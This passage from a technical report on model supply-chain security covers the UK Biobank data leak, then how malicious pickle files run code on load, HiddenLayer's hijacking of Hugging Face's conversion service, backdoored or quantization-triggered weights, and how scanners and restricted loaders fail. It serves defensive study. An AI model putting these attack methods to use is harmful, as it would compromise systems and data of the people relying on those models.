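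On 14 April 2026, an anonymous researcher warned UK Biobank that someone was selling its data on Xianyu, a Chinese marketplace owned by Alibaba. The charity found three listings that appeared to offer volunteers' records (UK Biobank, 2026). The first advertised tables on all 500,000 volunteers, including coded diagnoses. Institutions told the charity that, in two of the three cases, a person outside the approved project had used a registered colleague's account. The charity believes that the people involved modified the data before exporting it. Its research platform treated files modified in this way as results, and nothing checked whether results contained individual records.

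The download block therefore protected particular files but not the information in them. A researcher in a similar mail workspace could save customers' messages under a new name and take them out as "results". The charity already knew of the gap. In 2025, it had agreed with the government and NHS England, which runs the health service in England, to keep family doctors' records off the platform until output checks were in place. HDR UK's *How to strengthen health data research following the UK Biobank incident* judges that the charity had improved the setting where people used the data but lagged behind best practice in checking outputs.

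UK Biobank relied heavily on the institutions' accounts of what happened and could independently verify little of them. It has no clear explanation for part of the second case. Murray (2026) reported in *Minister of State statement to the House of Commons* that the vendor did not believe anyone had bought data from the listings before they were removed.

The charity closed the workspace while it added controls. SC Media's *UK Biobank prepares to reopen research platform following major data breach* reported that more than 20,000 researchers were without access and that the charity planned manual output checks, two-factor login and a 15-minute inactivity limit. Two-factor login makes a stolen password less useful, but a researcher who lends a colleague an account can also share the code. By November, according to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026), the charity was planning a phased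 reopening with closer vetting of researchers and institutions.

Manual checks take a lot of work, so the charity plans an automated system for early 2027. Machine learning makes such checks harder because researchers may want to export a trained model, which can memorise parts of its training data. A program that looks for rows of personal records would miss memorised data in a file of weights. Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, argues that technical safeguards such as workspaces and audit logs also need institutions that are accountable for what happens to the data after approval. At the mail provider, someone would have to read the export logs and have the authority to suspend an account.

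### Masking

Masking removes or replaces the details that identify people, but combinations of the ordinary facts that remain can still identify someone. Geekweek's *Alarm wokół UK Biobank. Badacze mogli przypadkowo publikować wrażliwe dane zdrowotne* reports an earlier Guardian investigation into UK Biobank data that researchers had accidentally posted online with their code. The data had no names, addresses or health-service numbers, which made the exposure less harmful. However, one file listed the sex, birth month and year, and dated diagnoses of more than 400,000 people. With one volunteer's consent, journalists found the matching record using only the birth month and year and details of a major operation.

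A rough calculation shows why so few facts were enough to identify someone. If the birth dates of 400,000 people are spread evenly over 30 years, about 1,100 people were born in each month of each year, and about 550 of them are of the same sex. If one person in 500 had a particular operation in a given year, those three facts leave about one candidate.

UK Biobank said it knew of no case in 14 years in which anyone had identified a participant without that person's active cooperation. The Guardian's test shows that identification is possible but does not measure how often it happens. The charity's Oversight Committee found a lack of hard evidence on the risk and recommended commissioning research.

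The risk also depends on who holds the data. Britain's data regulator published draft guidance on research data in August 2026, and Stephenson Harwood's *Data And Cyber Update* (2026) explains that the same dataset may be anonymous when one organisation holds it and personal when another does. A researcher at the mail provider who can search the customer database could undo masking that an outsider could not.

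Mail is harder to mask than tables of diagnoses. UK Biobank withholds free text from clinical notes because it may identify people, but a spam filter's input is mostly text. The provider can replace each address with a consistent code, which still shows that one sender wrote ten thousand messages. But the code hides that the sender's domain is one letter away from a bank's, which may be the best sign of fraud. Using the same code throughout also lets a reader gather all of one customer's messages and work out who the customer is.

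### Synthetic data

A synthetic dataset contains records that a program generates to resemble real ones. Caldarini recommends "statistically representative" synthetic data for development but offers no measurements of how well it works.

Synthetic data mainly distorts how features occur together. Suppose 10% of real messages come from a new domain, 10% mention an unpaid invoice, and 5% do both, because fraudsters often combine them. A generator that reproduces each feature's frequency but treats the features as independent will put both in only 1% of its messages. Each feature looks right on its own, but the filter gets a fifth as many examples of the combination that is most important for it to learn.

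A more faithful generator has to learn more from real mail, which increases the chance that it will reproduce an unusual message almost word for word. The provider should search the output for close matches to real messages before releasing it to development. It can measure how much the synthetic mail distorts the real mail by training one filter on each and testing both on real mail inside production. If the filter trained on synthetic mail does much worse, the synthetic data is still useful for checking that the software runs, but the provider should not use it to approve a release.

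### Mirrored live traffic

The provider can also test a new filter on live mail without affecting customers. The system sends each incoming message to both the current filter and the new one, but only the current filter decides what happens to the message. The system records the new filter's answer, compares the two, and then discards the new filter's answer. This tests the new filter on the real mix and volume of mail, including attacks that began that morning. Caldarini proposes read-only production mirrors for the same purpose, to validate models without disturbing the live service.

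Mirroring all the mail roughly doubles the computation spent on filtering. Mirroring a tenth adds much less computation, but the test again has too few rare frauds. The test also can't show how people would respond to the new filter's decisions. If the current filter blocks a message that the new one would deliver, the customer never sees it and can't report it as spam. When the filters disagree, someone has to judge which is right. If they disagree on 0.2% of a million messages a day, that means reviewing 2,000 private messages daily.

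The risk also depends on where the new filter runs. If the provider mirrors traffic into staging, new customer mail arrives there every day, and staging again needs the same protection as production. If the filter runs inside production, the mail stays there, but an untested model runs alongside it. If the model's file is a malicious pickle, it can run code when it is loaded, even if the provider ignores the model's answers.

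## Keeping executable model files out of production

NVIDIA's red team proposed a compromise in which researchers keep using pickle but production never loads it. Under this compromise, the mail provider's promotion gate converts each finished model into a file that holds only data. The gate has to open the pickle files to convert them, which exposes it to much of the danger that production avoids.

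### How a pickle file runs code

A pickle contains step-by-step instructions for rebuilding an object, whereas most data files describe the finished object. Python carries out these instructions with a small interpreter, which Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) call the Pickle Machine in *PICKLEBALL*. The interpreter keeps its working values on a stack, where the last item added is the first removed.

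Most of the instructions only create ordinary values such as numbers, text and lists. Others can import a Python function and call it, and legitimate models use these too. Kellas and colleagues give the example of a library that keeps a model's weights in a separate file. When the library saves the model, it writes into the pickle the name of a function that reads weights and the name of the file to read. Loading the pickle then takes four steps:

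1. An import instruction finds the named function and puts it on the stack.
2. Other instructions put the function's argument, the file name, on top of it.
3. An instruction called REDUCE takes both off the stack, calls the function with that argument and puts the result back.
4. A STOP instruction ends the program, and Python returns whatever is on top of the stack as the loaded model.

An attacker can name a different function in step 1, such as one that passes commands to the operating system, and the interpreter will call it the same way. The call happens before the loading program has a model to inspect. The file can still include the instructions for a working spam filter after the hostile ones, so the researcher may notice nothing wrong.

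Besides imports and calls, *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats instructions that alter existing objects as a risk. These instructions normally fill in a model's own lists and tables, but they can also change objects outside the model. In one attack the paper describes, a file edits a table that Python uses to look up functions by number, and a later instruction fetches a dangerous function by its number. Someone searching the file's imports for that function's name would not find it.

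A file's name doesn't reliably indicate whether it contains a pickle. PyTorch packs pickles inside ZIP archives, and other libraries use their own containers. Qin and colleagues examined 1,266 files that had suspicious extensions but no scan result from the site that hosted them. Loading required pickle for 685 of the files and not for 580, and one file was inaccessible. The provider would therefore do better to check each file's contents and accept only approved formats than to block a list of extensions.

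### Formats that hold data

The provider's main alternatives are Safetensors, ONNX and GGUF. All three store tensors, which are arrays of numbers such as the weights in one layer of a model, but they differ in what else they store.

| Format | What the file holds | What the live service must supply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pickle | Instructions for rebuilding almost any Python object | The Python libraries that the instructions refer to |
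| Safetensors | Tensors and a description of them | Code that defines the model's structure, and its settings |
| ONNX | Tensors and the mathematical operations that connect them | A program that can carry out those operations |
| GGUF | Tensors, often at reduced precision, with settings and the rules for splitting text into units | A program that supports that type of model |

Hugging Face, which runs the largest public site for sharing models, released the safetensors file format in September 2022. A safetensors file begins with an eight-byte number that gives the length of the header. The header lists each tensor's name, number type, dimensions and position, and the tensors' values follow it. The format has no instruction for calling a function. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) reports a hard limit of 100 MB on the header and describes safetensors as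 the default format on the company's site.

A simple format is easier to check. If a tensor starts at byte s and ends at byte e, and each number takes b bytes, then e − s must equal b times the product of the tensor's dimensions. For example, a 1,000-by-50 table of four-byte numbers must take exactly 200,000 bytes. The last tensor must also end where the file ends.

The original library did not make that last check. In March 2023, two consultants from the security firm Trail of Bits spent a week examining it. Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues (2023), in *Safetensors Library Security Assessment*, reported ten findings, none of high severity. Because the library ignored extra data at the end of a file, they could make one file that was valid both as safetensors and as a model in another format. The provider's gate might then test one model while a different program in production loaded the other.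 Hugging Face changed the library to reject extra data.

The audit also found that programs could read a header differently if it listed the same name twice. Hugging Face's library rejected such a file, but some other parsers for JSON, the header's text format, keep the first entry and others keep the last. The provider can avoid this mismatch by using the same version of the same library at the gate and in production. Dahlgren and colleagues counted nine findings as resolved by the end of April. Hugging Face reversed the fix for the tenth, which concerned empty tensors, because PyTorch produces them and the fix made models containing them unreadable.

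Researchers disagree about how safe ONNX is. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) lists it among formats that let an attacker inject code. Kellas and colleagues say only that it permits operations that someone could abuse in specific settings, and they know of no real attack. NVIDIA's red team recommends ONNX as less prone to code execution than pickle. The milder view seems better supported, because neither paper describes an ONNX file that can call arbitrary functions, as a pickle can. But an ONNX file still describes operations, so a production program has more to interpret than it would with a list of numbers.

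GGUF dates from August 2023 and suits large language models that run on ordinary computers. Qin and colleagues class it with safetensors as a format that restricts files to a fixed arrangement of data. Its usual advantage is quantization, which stores each weight as a small whole number and multiplies it by a shared scale when the model runs. With a scale of 0.1, a weight of 0.37 is stored as 4 and restored as 0.4. This makes the file smaller but slightly changes the weights from their trained values.

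Safetensors suits the spam filter best. It stores the weights unchanged, and the filter's structure stays in source code that a colleague can review. The provider could consider ONNX if it wanted to keep the researchers' Python code out of production.

### How many models still use pickle

Hugging Face keeps each model and its supporting files in a folder called a repository. Kellas and colleagues found that 44.9% of repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month contained a pickle file in March 2025. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) reports that monthly downloads of repositories with pickle models rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion over two years. About 1.7 billion of the 2.1 billion were from repositories that also offered safetensors, so the total doesn't show how often anyone loaded the pickle file.

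Qin and colleagues found pickle-based models in 929 of 10,023 popular repositories, or 9.3%. This is much lower than the earlier share, but the difference doesn't measure a decline because the two studies used different samples and methods. Qin and colleagues used a similar download threshold but looked only at repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, while the earlier count also included older ones. The earlier count relied on file extensions, whereas Qin and colleagues used scan results and checked uncertain files by other means.

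The overall share of repositories containing pickles could have fallen without anyone converting a model. The March 2025 count covered 16,661 repositories, of which about 7,480 contained pickles. If all 16,661 had stayed popular and kept the same files, adding the newer group would give about 8,410 with pickles out of 26,684, or 32%.

Older models seem to be moving to safetensors slowly. Casey and colleagues studied Hugging Face's free conversion tool, which creates a safetensors copy of a model and proposes it to the owner. In data from August 2024, 83.5% of the proposals were still open and owners had accepted only 13.9%. But the acceptance rate rose from 12.7% for proposals made in 2023 to 30.6% for those made in 2024.

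So a researcher at the mail provider who starts from a recent public model can probably download it as safetensors. Pickles are more likely to reach the promotion gate when the model is old or when the researcher has saved an experiment in PyTorch's usual format.

### The route through the gate

The gate can handle such a file in nine steps, which establish different things about it.

| Step | What it establishes |
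| --- | --- |
| 1. Receive the file in an isolated worker | Exactly which file arrived and which account sent it |
| 2. Load it there | Python can rebuild a model from it |
| 3. Write the tensors as safetensors | The release file holds numbers and no pickle instructions |
| 4. Compare its outputs with the original's | The conversion preserved the filter's answers on the test messages |
| 5. Discard the original | Production has no pickle to load by mistake |
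| 6. Sign the result | The holder of a particular key signed these files, and nobody has changed them since |
| 7. Record its origin | Which input, software and settings the gate reports using |
| 8. Obtain approval | A named person accepted the evidence |
| 9. Verify the signature at deployment | Production received the approved files |

Most of the danger is in step 2, because a malicious pickle file runs its code there. The worker should be a temporary machine with no passwords, keys, network connection or other models. The gate copies one file in, takes the result out and destroys the machine.

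HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face*, published in February 2024, shows what can happen without these precautions. It describes an attack on the hosted version of Hugging Face's conversion tool, which loaded pickles with PyTorch's ordinary loader. HiddenLayer, a security company, submitted a model containing test code. The live service ran it and contacted a server the researchers controlled. The service also held the login token of the official account that proposed changes to model owners. HiddenLayer did not take the token, but concluded that a thief could have used it to send altered models to any repository under a trusted name.

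The service had a safety check that compared the sizes of the original and converted files and stopped the conversion if they differed by more than 1%. The check ran in the same process as the model, so code in the hostile model replaced it with a function that always passed. In a copy of the service that HiddenLayer built, changes of this kind persisted between users. An attacker who did the same on the real service could have altered every model submitted afterwards.

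Trail of Bits had reported the unsafe loading in the same script almost a year earlier. It recommended warning users immediately and, if possible, switching to a restricted loading mode later. Hugging Face added a warning and a confirmation prompt, and the auditors marked the finding as resolved. The warning may protect someone who runs the script by hand, but nobody sees it when a web service converts files automatically.

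The mail provider should therefore assume that a hostile file controls everything in the worker, including the conversion script. A program outside the worker has to collect the resulting safetensors file, limit its size, check every part of it and reject it if it isn't valid. Production can then use a valid file without running the pickle instructions, even if the worker was attacked.

An attacker who controls the worker can replace the filter's weights with any others of the right size and still produce a valid file. The gate should therefore test the converted filter on a clean machine, using messages that the worker never had.

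### Checking that the converted model still works

Conversion can also damage a harmless model. Casey and colleagues read 27 conversion proposals on which at least two people had commented. Developers reported corrupted files, models that wouldn't load and models that performed worse after conversion. In one case, the converted file gave the answers of an ordinary model instead of those of the refined version. We can't tell from 27 discussions how often this happens, but the provider has reason to compare outputs.

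Safetensors should preserve every number, so the gate can first require the original and converted tensors to match exactly. It can then run the same test messages through both versions of the filter and require |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε for every message x, where f(x) is the original's spam score, g(x) is the converted filter's score, and ε is a small allowance for differences in how computers round numbers. The original has to run in an isolated worker for this comparison too.

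A quantized file needs a looser test, because its weights have changed. The gate might count the messages that cross the spam threshold in either direction. Suppose it tests 10,000 randomly chosen messages and none crosses. If the true rate of changed decisions is d, the chance of this result is (1 − d)^10,000, which falls below 5% once d exceeds about 0.03%. The provider can be fairly confident that the rate is no higher than 0.03%, but that could still mean 300 changed decisions in a day's mail of a million messages.

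The comparison is reliable only if the original file contains no malicious code, because such code in a pickle file can detect the test and return whatever scores make the two versions agree. Even without such code, random messages are unlikely to include the secret trigger for a backdoor in the model. The converted filter's own test results therefore matter more for approval than its agreement with the original.

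After the comparison, the gate deletes its copy of the pickle and keeps only the file's fingerprint. Casey and colleagues found that 98.7% of public repositories that had adopted safetensors still kept their old PyTorch files. A program that looks for safetensors but falls back to pickle when something goes wrong would still be open to attack. The researchers can keep the original pickle in development, where the provider may need it to investigate a fault or repeat the conversion.

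### Signing the release

To sign a model, the gate computes a cryptographic hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. It then signs the list of hashes with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed the list and that the files still match it.

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard way to sign models. A single signature, stored apart from the model, can cover the weights, configuration files and tokenizer (the rules that split text into units). The provider doesn't have to repackage the model or use a particular file format.

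Signing everything together matters because small supporting files can change what a model does. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that alters templates and metadata, which are often unsigned even when the weights are signed. According to the paper, signing the whole release and checking it when the model runs prevents the attack. For the spam filter, the signed set should include the score above which a message counts as spam, because an attacker who raised that threshold above any possible score would disable the filter without changing its weights.

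The key also needs protection, because a malicious pickle could use a key stored on the conversion worker to sign its own output. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes an alternative to long-lived keys, in which the training workflow obtains a certificate that lasts only long enough to sign one model. The certificate identifies the person or automated job responsible, and a log records the signing. If an insider signs a model without permission, the company can find the entry, but only if someone reads the log.

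At the mail provider, a signing service outside the worker could sign once the technical checks pass. The approver would then sign a record listing the same fingerprints, and production would require both signatures. Clark and Wilson's separation of duty also applies to the approver.

The approver's signature shows who approved a file, but it doesn't prove that the file is harmless or how the gate produced it.

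### Recording where the model came from

A provenance record describes how a file was made. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) lists what the record should include under SLSA, a framework for securing software supply chains: the identity of the system that built the software, the instructions and settings it used, and fingerprints of the other software it relied on. For the spam filter, the provider would add fingerprints of the original pickle and the training data, and the version of the conversion program.

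Such a record is most useful if someone else can repeat the conversion and get the same file. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, tested whether public GGUF files allow this. Of the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, 198 contained suitable files. Under the paper's rules, none of these recorded enough information to repeat the conversion. GGUF has no field for details of the computer and compiler, and the accompanying descriptions omitted them too, although 19 named the version of the conversion software.

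Their rules were strict, and a result of zero does not mean that the conversions were impossible to repeat. Liu and Tsai tried to repeat them for four repositories that disclosed most of their inputs. Using only the published information, they could not reproduce any of the files in a common four-bit format. After they supplied a missing compiler setting and, for some models, a missing list of the precision at which to store each tensor, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly on one common type of processor and five of eight on another.

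The compiler setting determines whether a computer calculating a × b + c rounds after the multiplication and again after the addition, or only once at the end. The results may differ very slightly, which can lead the converter to choose a different scale for a group of weights and write different bytes. Fixing the setting gave identical files on every system Liu and Tsai tested and made the model only 0.06% worse on a standard measure of how well it predicts text.

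An exact match matters because a gate that accepts "nearly identical" files could let a tampered one through. Liu and Tsai found that an attacker could alter up to about 0.2% of the weights, in small, evenly spread steps, before the changes stood out from normal differences between computers. Their statistical test did not detect an alteration aimed at a particular part of the model.

The mail provider controls its own gate, so it can record all the details that the public repositories left out. It could also run the safetensors conversion on two separately managed workers and compare the results. A mismatch might reveal that someone had tampered with one of the workers. But a hostile pickle would probably produce the same bad weights on both, so a match would not prove that the original file was good.

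### Verifying the model at deployment

A signature protects production only if the production system checks it and does not start when the check fails. Maruseac, who leads the OpenSSF signing project, recommends checking the signature when someone uploads a model, selects it for deployment or uses it to build another model. The deployment check is the most important for the provider, since an intruder might replace the filter after it has been approved.

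Common serving systems don't necessarily check the signatures of the models they download. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, studied KServe, which runs models on clusters of computers managed by Kubernetes. Kubernetes can check a program's signature before starting it, but KServe usually downloads the model after that check, from a storage address that someone may have redirected to a different file. The check therefore doesn't cover the model, and according to Kliukovkin, operators still have to set up signature checks for models by hand.

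Kliukovkin, who contributes to KServe, has proposed adding the check to the component that downloads the model. Calculating the fingerprint during the download added less than 0.1% to the delivery time, while rereading the whole file afterwards added as much as 53%. These are Kliukovkin's own measurements, and KServe had not adopted the proposal when the paper appeared. Still, they suggest that delivery time is a weak reason for skipping the check.

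Another option is to package the model as a container image, the form in which Kubernetes receives ordinary programs. Kubernetes's existing controls can then check the model before anything starts. Further copies also start faster, because the computer keeps the image. In Kliukovkin's tests with a 140 GB model, starting another copy took 11.7 seconds, compared with 40.7 minutes when the system downloaded the model again. But the first delivery took up to twice as long as a plain download.

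The provider should also configure production to accept only a model with the expected fingerprint. An old version of the filter still has a valid signature, even if the provider withdrew it because spammers had learned to evade it. If production accepted any signed model, an intruder could bring the old version back. Requiring a specific fingerprint prevents this unless the intruder can also change the deployment settings.

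In Kliukovkin's design, the system verifies the model once, but another program with access to the same storage could alter it afterward. If only the serving program restarts, it may load the altered copy without a new check. The design reduces this risk by giving the serving program read-only access to the model, but the provider must still keep other programs from writing to that storage.

### Code beside the weights

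Loading a model can run outside code even when its weights file contains only data. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found this problem in three open-source libraries, NeMo (from NVIDIA), Uni2TS (from Salesforce) and FlexTok (from researchers at Apple and the Swiss university EPFL).

All three libraries read a model's settings from metadata and passed them to Hydra, a tool that builds Python objects from a written description. Hydra would call any Python function the metadata named, with any arguments it supplied, though the libraries' developers apparently expected it to name only the parts of a model. An attacker could therefore use a settings file to run code, much as they could with a pickle.

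Uni2TS and FlexTok worked only with safetensors. In Uni2TS, the dangerous text could be in a separate settings file beside the weights. FlexTok could also read it from the metadata section of the safetensors file. In both cases the format worked as intended, since it only stored text, but the library treated that text as something to run.

Unit 42 told the developers in April 2025, and all three projects released fixes that restrict what the metadata can name. NeMo's fix also checks what each name refers to, because a harmless-looking name may lead to a dangerous function. As of December 2025, Unit 42 had found no attacks that used these flaws, but it had counted over 100 Python libraries used by models on Hugging Face, almost 50 of which used Hydra in some way. It did not report how many of the libraries using Hydra were vulnerable.

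Ordinary software bugs can have similar effects. JFrog's *Machine Learning Bug Bonanza* (2024) described a way to overwrite files through PyTorch even when the user had chosen its "weights only" setting. The attack used TorchScript, a PyTorch format that can contain a program as well as weights. It took effect when the user gave the loaded model input, so a gate that only loaded the file would have missed it. An attacker could use the attack to replace a pickle file that another program would later open.

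JFrog, a software security company, advises people never to load untrusted models, even in formats that seem safe. The mail provider can't follow that literally if it wants to use public models, but it can generate its own settings file at the gate instead of copying the one that came with the model. It can also remove optional metadata, keep the loading library up to date and prevent the live filter from writing to files it doesn't need.

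### Models that need their own code

Safetensors stores no model structure, so a model with an unusual design needs Python code alongside its weights. Hugging Face's Transformers library can download and run such code from the model's repository if the user sets the "trust_remote_code" option. According to *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026), safeguards of this kind have been little used because of compatibility problems.

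The provider should not let production download code in this way, because the repository's owner could change the code after approval. An engineer can instead copy a fixed version into the provider's own source code, review it and release it like any other software. This takes work, but a reviewer can at least read the code.

Neither the review nor the conversion removes behaviour that an attacker has trained into the weights. Quantization could even introduce a problem, since an attacker might choose weights that behave well until the converter rounds them. According to Liu and Tsai, repeating a conversion cannot detect weights crafted in this way. The provider therefore has to test the converted file it will use, and should know where the training data and any borrowed weights came from.

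Some pickles also contain more than tensors. A spam filter built with scikit-learn, a library for simpler models, may include a Python object that counts words before the model scores a message. The provider can sometimes save the word list as plain data and rewrite the counting step as reviewed code. If the object comes from an old library that nobody fully understands, rewriting it may change the filter's results, and the team may decide it must keep the pickle.

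## Loading files that cannot be converted

If the mail provider keeps an old spam filter as a pickle, some machine has to load that pickle every time the filter starts. The provider can limit which functions the loading program may call, scan the file beforehand, or load it where hostile code can do little damage.

| Control | What it stops | How it fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restricted loader, which permits only a listed set of functions | Calls to any function that is not on the list | It rejects harmless models that need other functions, or a bug lets code run anyway |
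| Model scanner, which inspects a file without loading it | The loading of files that it recognises as dangerous | It passes a malicious file, flags a harmless one or reaches no verdict |
| Isolated process or virtual machine | Hostile code reaching other systems | The code misuses whatever is inside, or gets out through a flaw or a shared resource |

### PyTorch's weights-only loader

A restricted loader imports a function named in a pickle only if the name is on a list of permitted names, and otherwise stops with an error. The best-known example is PyTorch's weights-only loader, which programs select with the "weights_only" setting. Its default list, which Qin and colleagues reproduce from version 2.13.0, consists mainly of number types, simple containers and the functions that rebuild tensors. The list does not include functions that pass commands to the operating system.

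According to Kellas and colleagues, the loader first appeared as an option in PyTorch 1.13, in late 2022. PyTorch's *BC-Breaking Change*, a November 2024 developer forum post, says the project had warned users since version 2.4 that the loader would become the default. The change took effect in test builds at that time and in ordinary releases from version 2.6. PyTorch's announcement of that release called the change an important security improvement and warned that it would break existing programs.

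Kellas and colleagues estimated how many models the loader would reject. They took the 1,500 most popular Hugging Face repositories that offered only pickle models, listed the functions in each file without loading it, and compared those functions with the loader's default list. The download or the analysis failed for 74 repositories. The loader would reject at least one model in 219 (15.4%) of the other 1,426. Those 219 repositories had 79.6 million downloads in one month.

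Only 36 functions caused all these rejections, and many came from well-known libraries such as NumPy. PyTorch lets users add functions to the list, but they have to decide which ones are safe. Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* gives four conditions for a safe import. The import must not be able to run code, read or change the attributes of objects, fetch other Python objects, or start another round of unpickling. Someone at the mail provider would have to check every function that the old filter needs against all four conditions.

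Some libraries turn off the loader's restriction instead. Flair, a library for analysing text, does so because its models need functions that are not on the default list. One of those models, which finds names in English text, has had over a million downloads. The new default does not protect a researcher who opens this model through flair, even if they have installed a recent version of PyTorch and changed no settings. The provider can check for this by giving each library a harmless test file that calls an unlisted function, which will load only if the restriction is off.

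### Flaws in the loaders

Even a good list does not protect users if the program that applies it has a bug. In April 2025, OSV's *PYSEC-2025-41* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, recorded that an attacker could run commands through PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier even with the weights-only setting on. Version 2.6.0 fixed the flaw. The original report, reproduced in OSV's *PyTorch*, noted that PyTorch's documentation had treated the setting as safe. A question on PyTorch's developer forum links the fix to a change that stops the restricted loader from opening TorchScript files, the format in which JFrog had found a problem in 2024.

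MITRE's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026), published that January, describes a second flaw. In versions before 2.10.0, a malicious file could corrupt the loading program's memory and possibly run code. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1856* traces the problem to missing checks on some pickle instructions and on whether the amount of stored data matched the declared amount. Three days after publication, the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed no known exploitation.

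Fixes can take a long time to reach users who install PyTorch through an operating system. Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* lists PyTorch 1.13.1 and 2.6.0, each packaged in a different Debian release, as vulnerable to the second flaw. The newer package has the safer default but not the fix, and the older one has neither. The mail provider therefore needs to check the installed version as well as the setting. PyTorch's developers have also become more cautious about the setting. In October 2025 they added its limitations to the security policy and the loading instructions, according to the revision history of PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*.

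Keras, another machine-learning library, has a comparable setting called "safe_mode". *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) says its researchers reported that the setting did not cover an older file format. Google's security team declined to treat this as a flaw to fix, explaining that it no longer considered safe_mode reliable enough to be a security boundary, though it added that the Keras team might disagree. The paper reports that the Keras developers did fix the problem, in version 3.11.3. Google's advice seems right for the provider too. A restricted loader is worth using, but if a machine has no other protection, a single bug in the loader could let an attacker run code on it.

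### PickleBall's custom lists

PyTorch's default list suits PyTorch's own models. Kellas and colleagues' tool, PickleBall, works out a separate list for each library by reading its source code. It can do this because a harmless pickle needs only the functions that rebuild one kind of model, and the library's code shows most of what that model contains.

Suppose a library defines a spam filter as an object with two parts, a word counter and a tensor of weights. PickleBall would build the policy for it as follows:

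1. It puts the filter's class (the code that defines this type of object) in a queue.
2. It takes a class from the queue and checks whether the class names a special function for rebuilding its objects.
3. If there is one, PickleBall permits files to import and call that function, and adds the types of the function's inputs to the queue.
4. If there isn't, it permits files to import the class, and adds the class's variants and the types of its parts to the queue.
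5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the queue is empty.

Step 4 adds the word counter and the tensor to the queue, and step 3 adds the function that rebuilds the tensor to the policy. A function that runs system commands is never added, because no part of the filter requires it.

The policy has separate lists for importing and calling because many classes only need to be imported. In the tests, PickleBall's policies allowed between 767 and 1,816 imports but only 61 to 64 calls. The separation matters because the analysis sometimes permits more than a model needs, and an unnecessary import does less harm if the file can't call it.

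The analysis can also miss something in a harmless model, such as training notes that the library's users added later. When PickleBall finds an import that isn't on the list, it puts an empty placeholder in the model and raises an error only if something tries to use the placeholder. A filter with unlisted training notes can therefore still classify mail, as long as it never reads the notes.

Kellas and colleagues tested PickleBall on 252 benign models from 16 libraries. They counted a model as loaded only if it gave the same answer as under the ordinary loader. PickleBall loaded 201 of them (79.8%), compared with 157 (62.3%) for the weights-only loader. PickleBall also blocked all 84 files in the malicious set. Qin and colleagues later found that one of those files was harmless, so PickleBall stopped 83 real attacks and rejected one more good model.

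Most of the failures came from two versions of YOLO, a family of image-recognition models. PickleBall loaded 19 of 63 YOLO models and 182 of the 189 others, or 96%. The YOLO files used inconsistent names for the same components, so the names did not match those in the policy. Some other models failed because they loaded a second pickle while running, or used a component that the library had since abandoned. Because results varied so much between libraries, the overall rate of 79.8% is not a reliable estimate for any particular one.

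The tool built by Kellas and colleagues adds little delay. Generating a policy took a median of 14 seconds, and enforcing it added a median of 1.75% to the loading time. But they had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries before the tool could analyse them, and they took part of the policy for PyTorch's own components from the weights-only loader. The 16 libraries did not include scikit-learn, which the provider's old filter uses, so the provider would have to generate and test its own policy.

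PickleBall also assumes that the library is trustworthy. An attacker might still do harm by combining permitted functions in ways their developers did not intend. Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack on PickleBall but did not rule one out.

### What scanners miss and what they leave unjudged

Scanners don't change how a model loads, so they cause fewer compatibility problems than restricted loaders. Most look for the names of functions in the file. ModelScan uses a list of dangerous functions, Fickling uses a list of safe ones, and PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses on its site, combines the two.

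A function's name alone often can't show whether the file that uses it is malicious. Many YOLO models use a general Python function that fetches part of an object by name. An attacker could use the same function, so ModelScan, PickleScan and Fickling all flag these models. Qin and colleagues inspected by hand the 21 recent popular files in their sample that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe", and found nothing malicious in any of them.

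Their own scanner, DITTO, is meant to identify what a file does with each function. It uses the machine-learning library's own loader to find the pickle instructions, then simulates them without carrying out any import, call or change that could be dangerous. DITTO discards routine steps and passes the rest to a language model, which checks whether they look like ordinary model loading. DITTO takes about 4.2 seconds per file, while the other three scanners each take about 0.2 seconds.

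A scanner can also run out of time, fail to read a file or finish without deciding whether it is safe. *Beyond F1* (Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues, 2026), a study by four eBay employees, counted these outcomes separately from wrong verdicts. It grouped renamed and altered copies of the same file into families so that near-duplicates would not inflate the results. Of the 135 families with a known answer, 70 were malicious and 65 benign.

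ModelScan returned correct verdicts on 67 families but no verdict on the other 68, 48 of which were malicious. Its accuracy score is perfect because it counts only the verdicts returned, but ModelScan identified just 22 of the 70 malicious families.

The table below shows the main results from four sets of tests. The last two columns count only files or families for which the scanner returned a verdict.

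| Scanner | Test set | Verdicts reached | Malicious ones passed | Benign ones flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ModelScan | PickleBall's | 336 of 336 | 9 of 84 | 16 of 252 |
| ModelScan | DITTO's | 833 of 1,051 | 8.4% | 4.9% |
| ModelScan | eBay's | 67 of 135 | 0 of 22 | 0 of 45 |
| PickleScan | DITTO's | 1,033 of 1,051 | 0% | 28.7% |
| Fickling | DITTO's | 1,039 of 1,051 | 1.2% | 99.5% |
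| Fickling | eBay's | 110 of 135 | 0 of 60 | 50 of 50 |
| Fickling | Its makers' | Not stated | 0% | 1% |
| ModelAudit | eBay's | 135 of 135 | 0 of 70 | 60 of 65 |
| DITTO | DITTO's | 1,051 of 1,051 | 0 of 92 | 0.7% |

The first row probably includes some scans that never reached a verdict. Kellas and colleagues checked only whether a scanner raised an alert, so an unfinished scan of a benign file would have looked like a correct pass.

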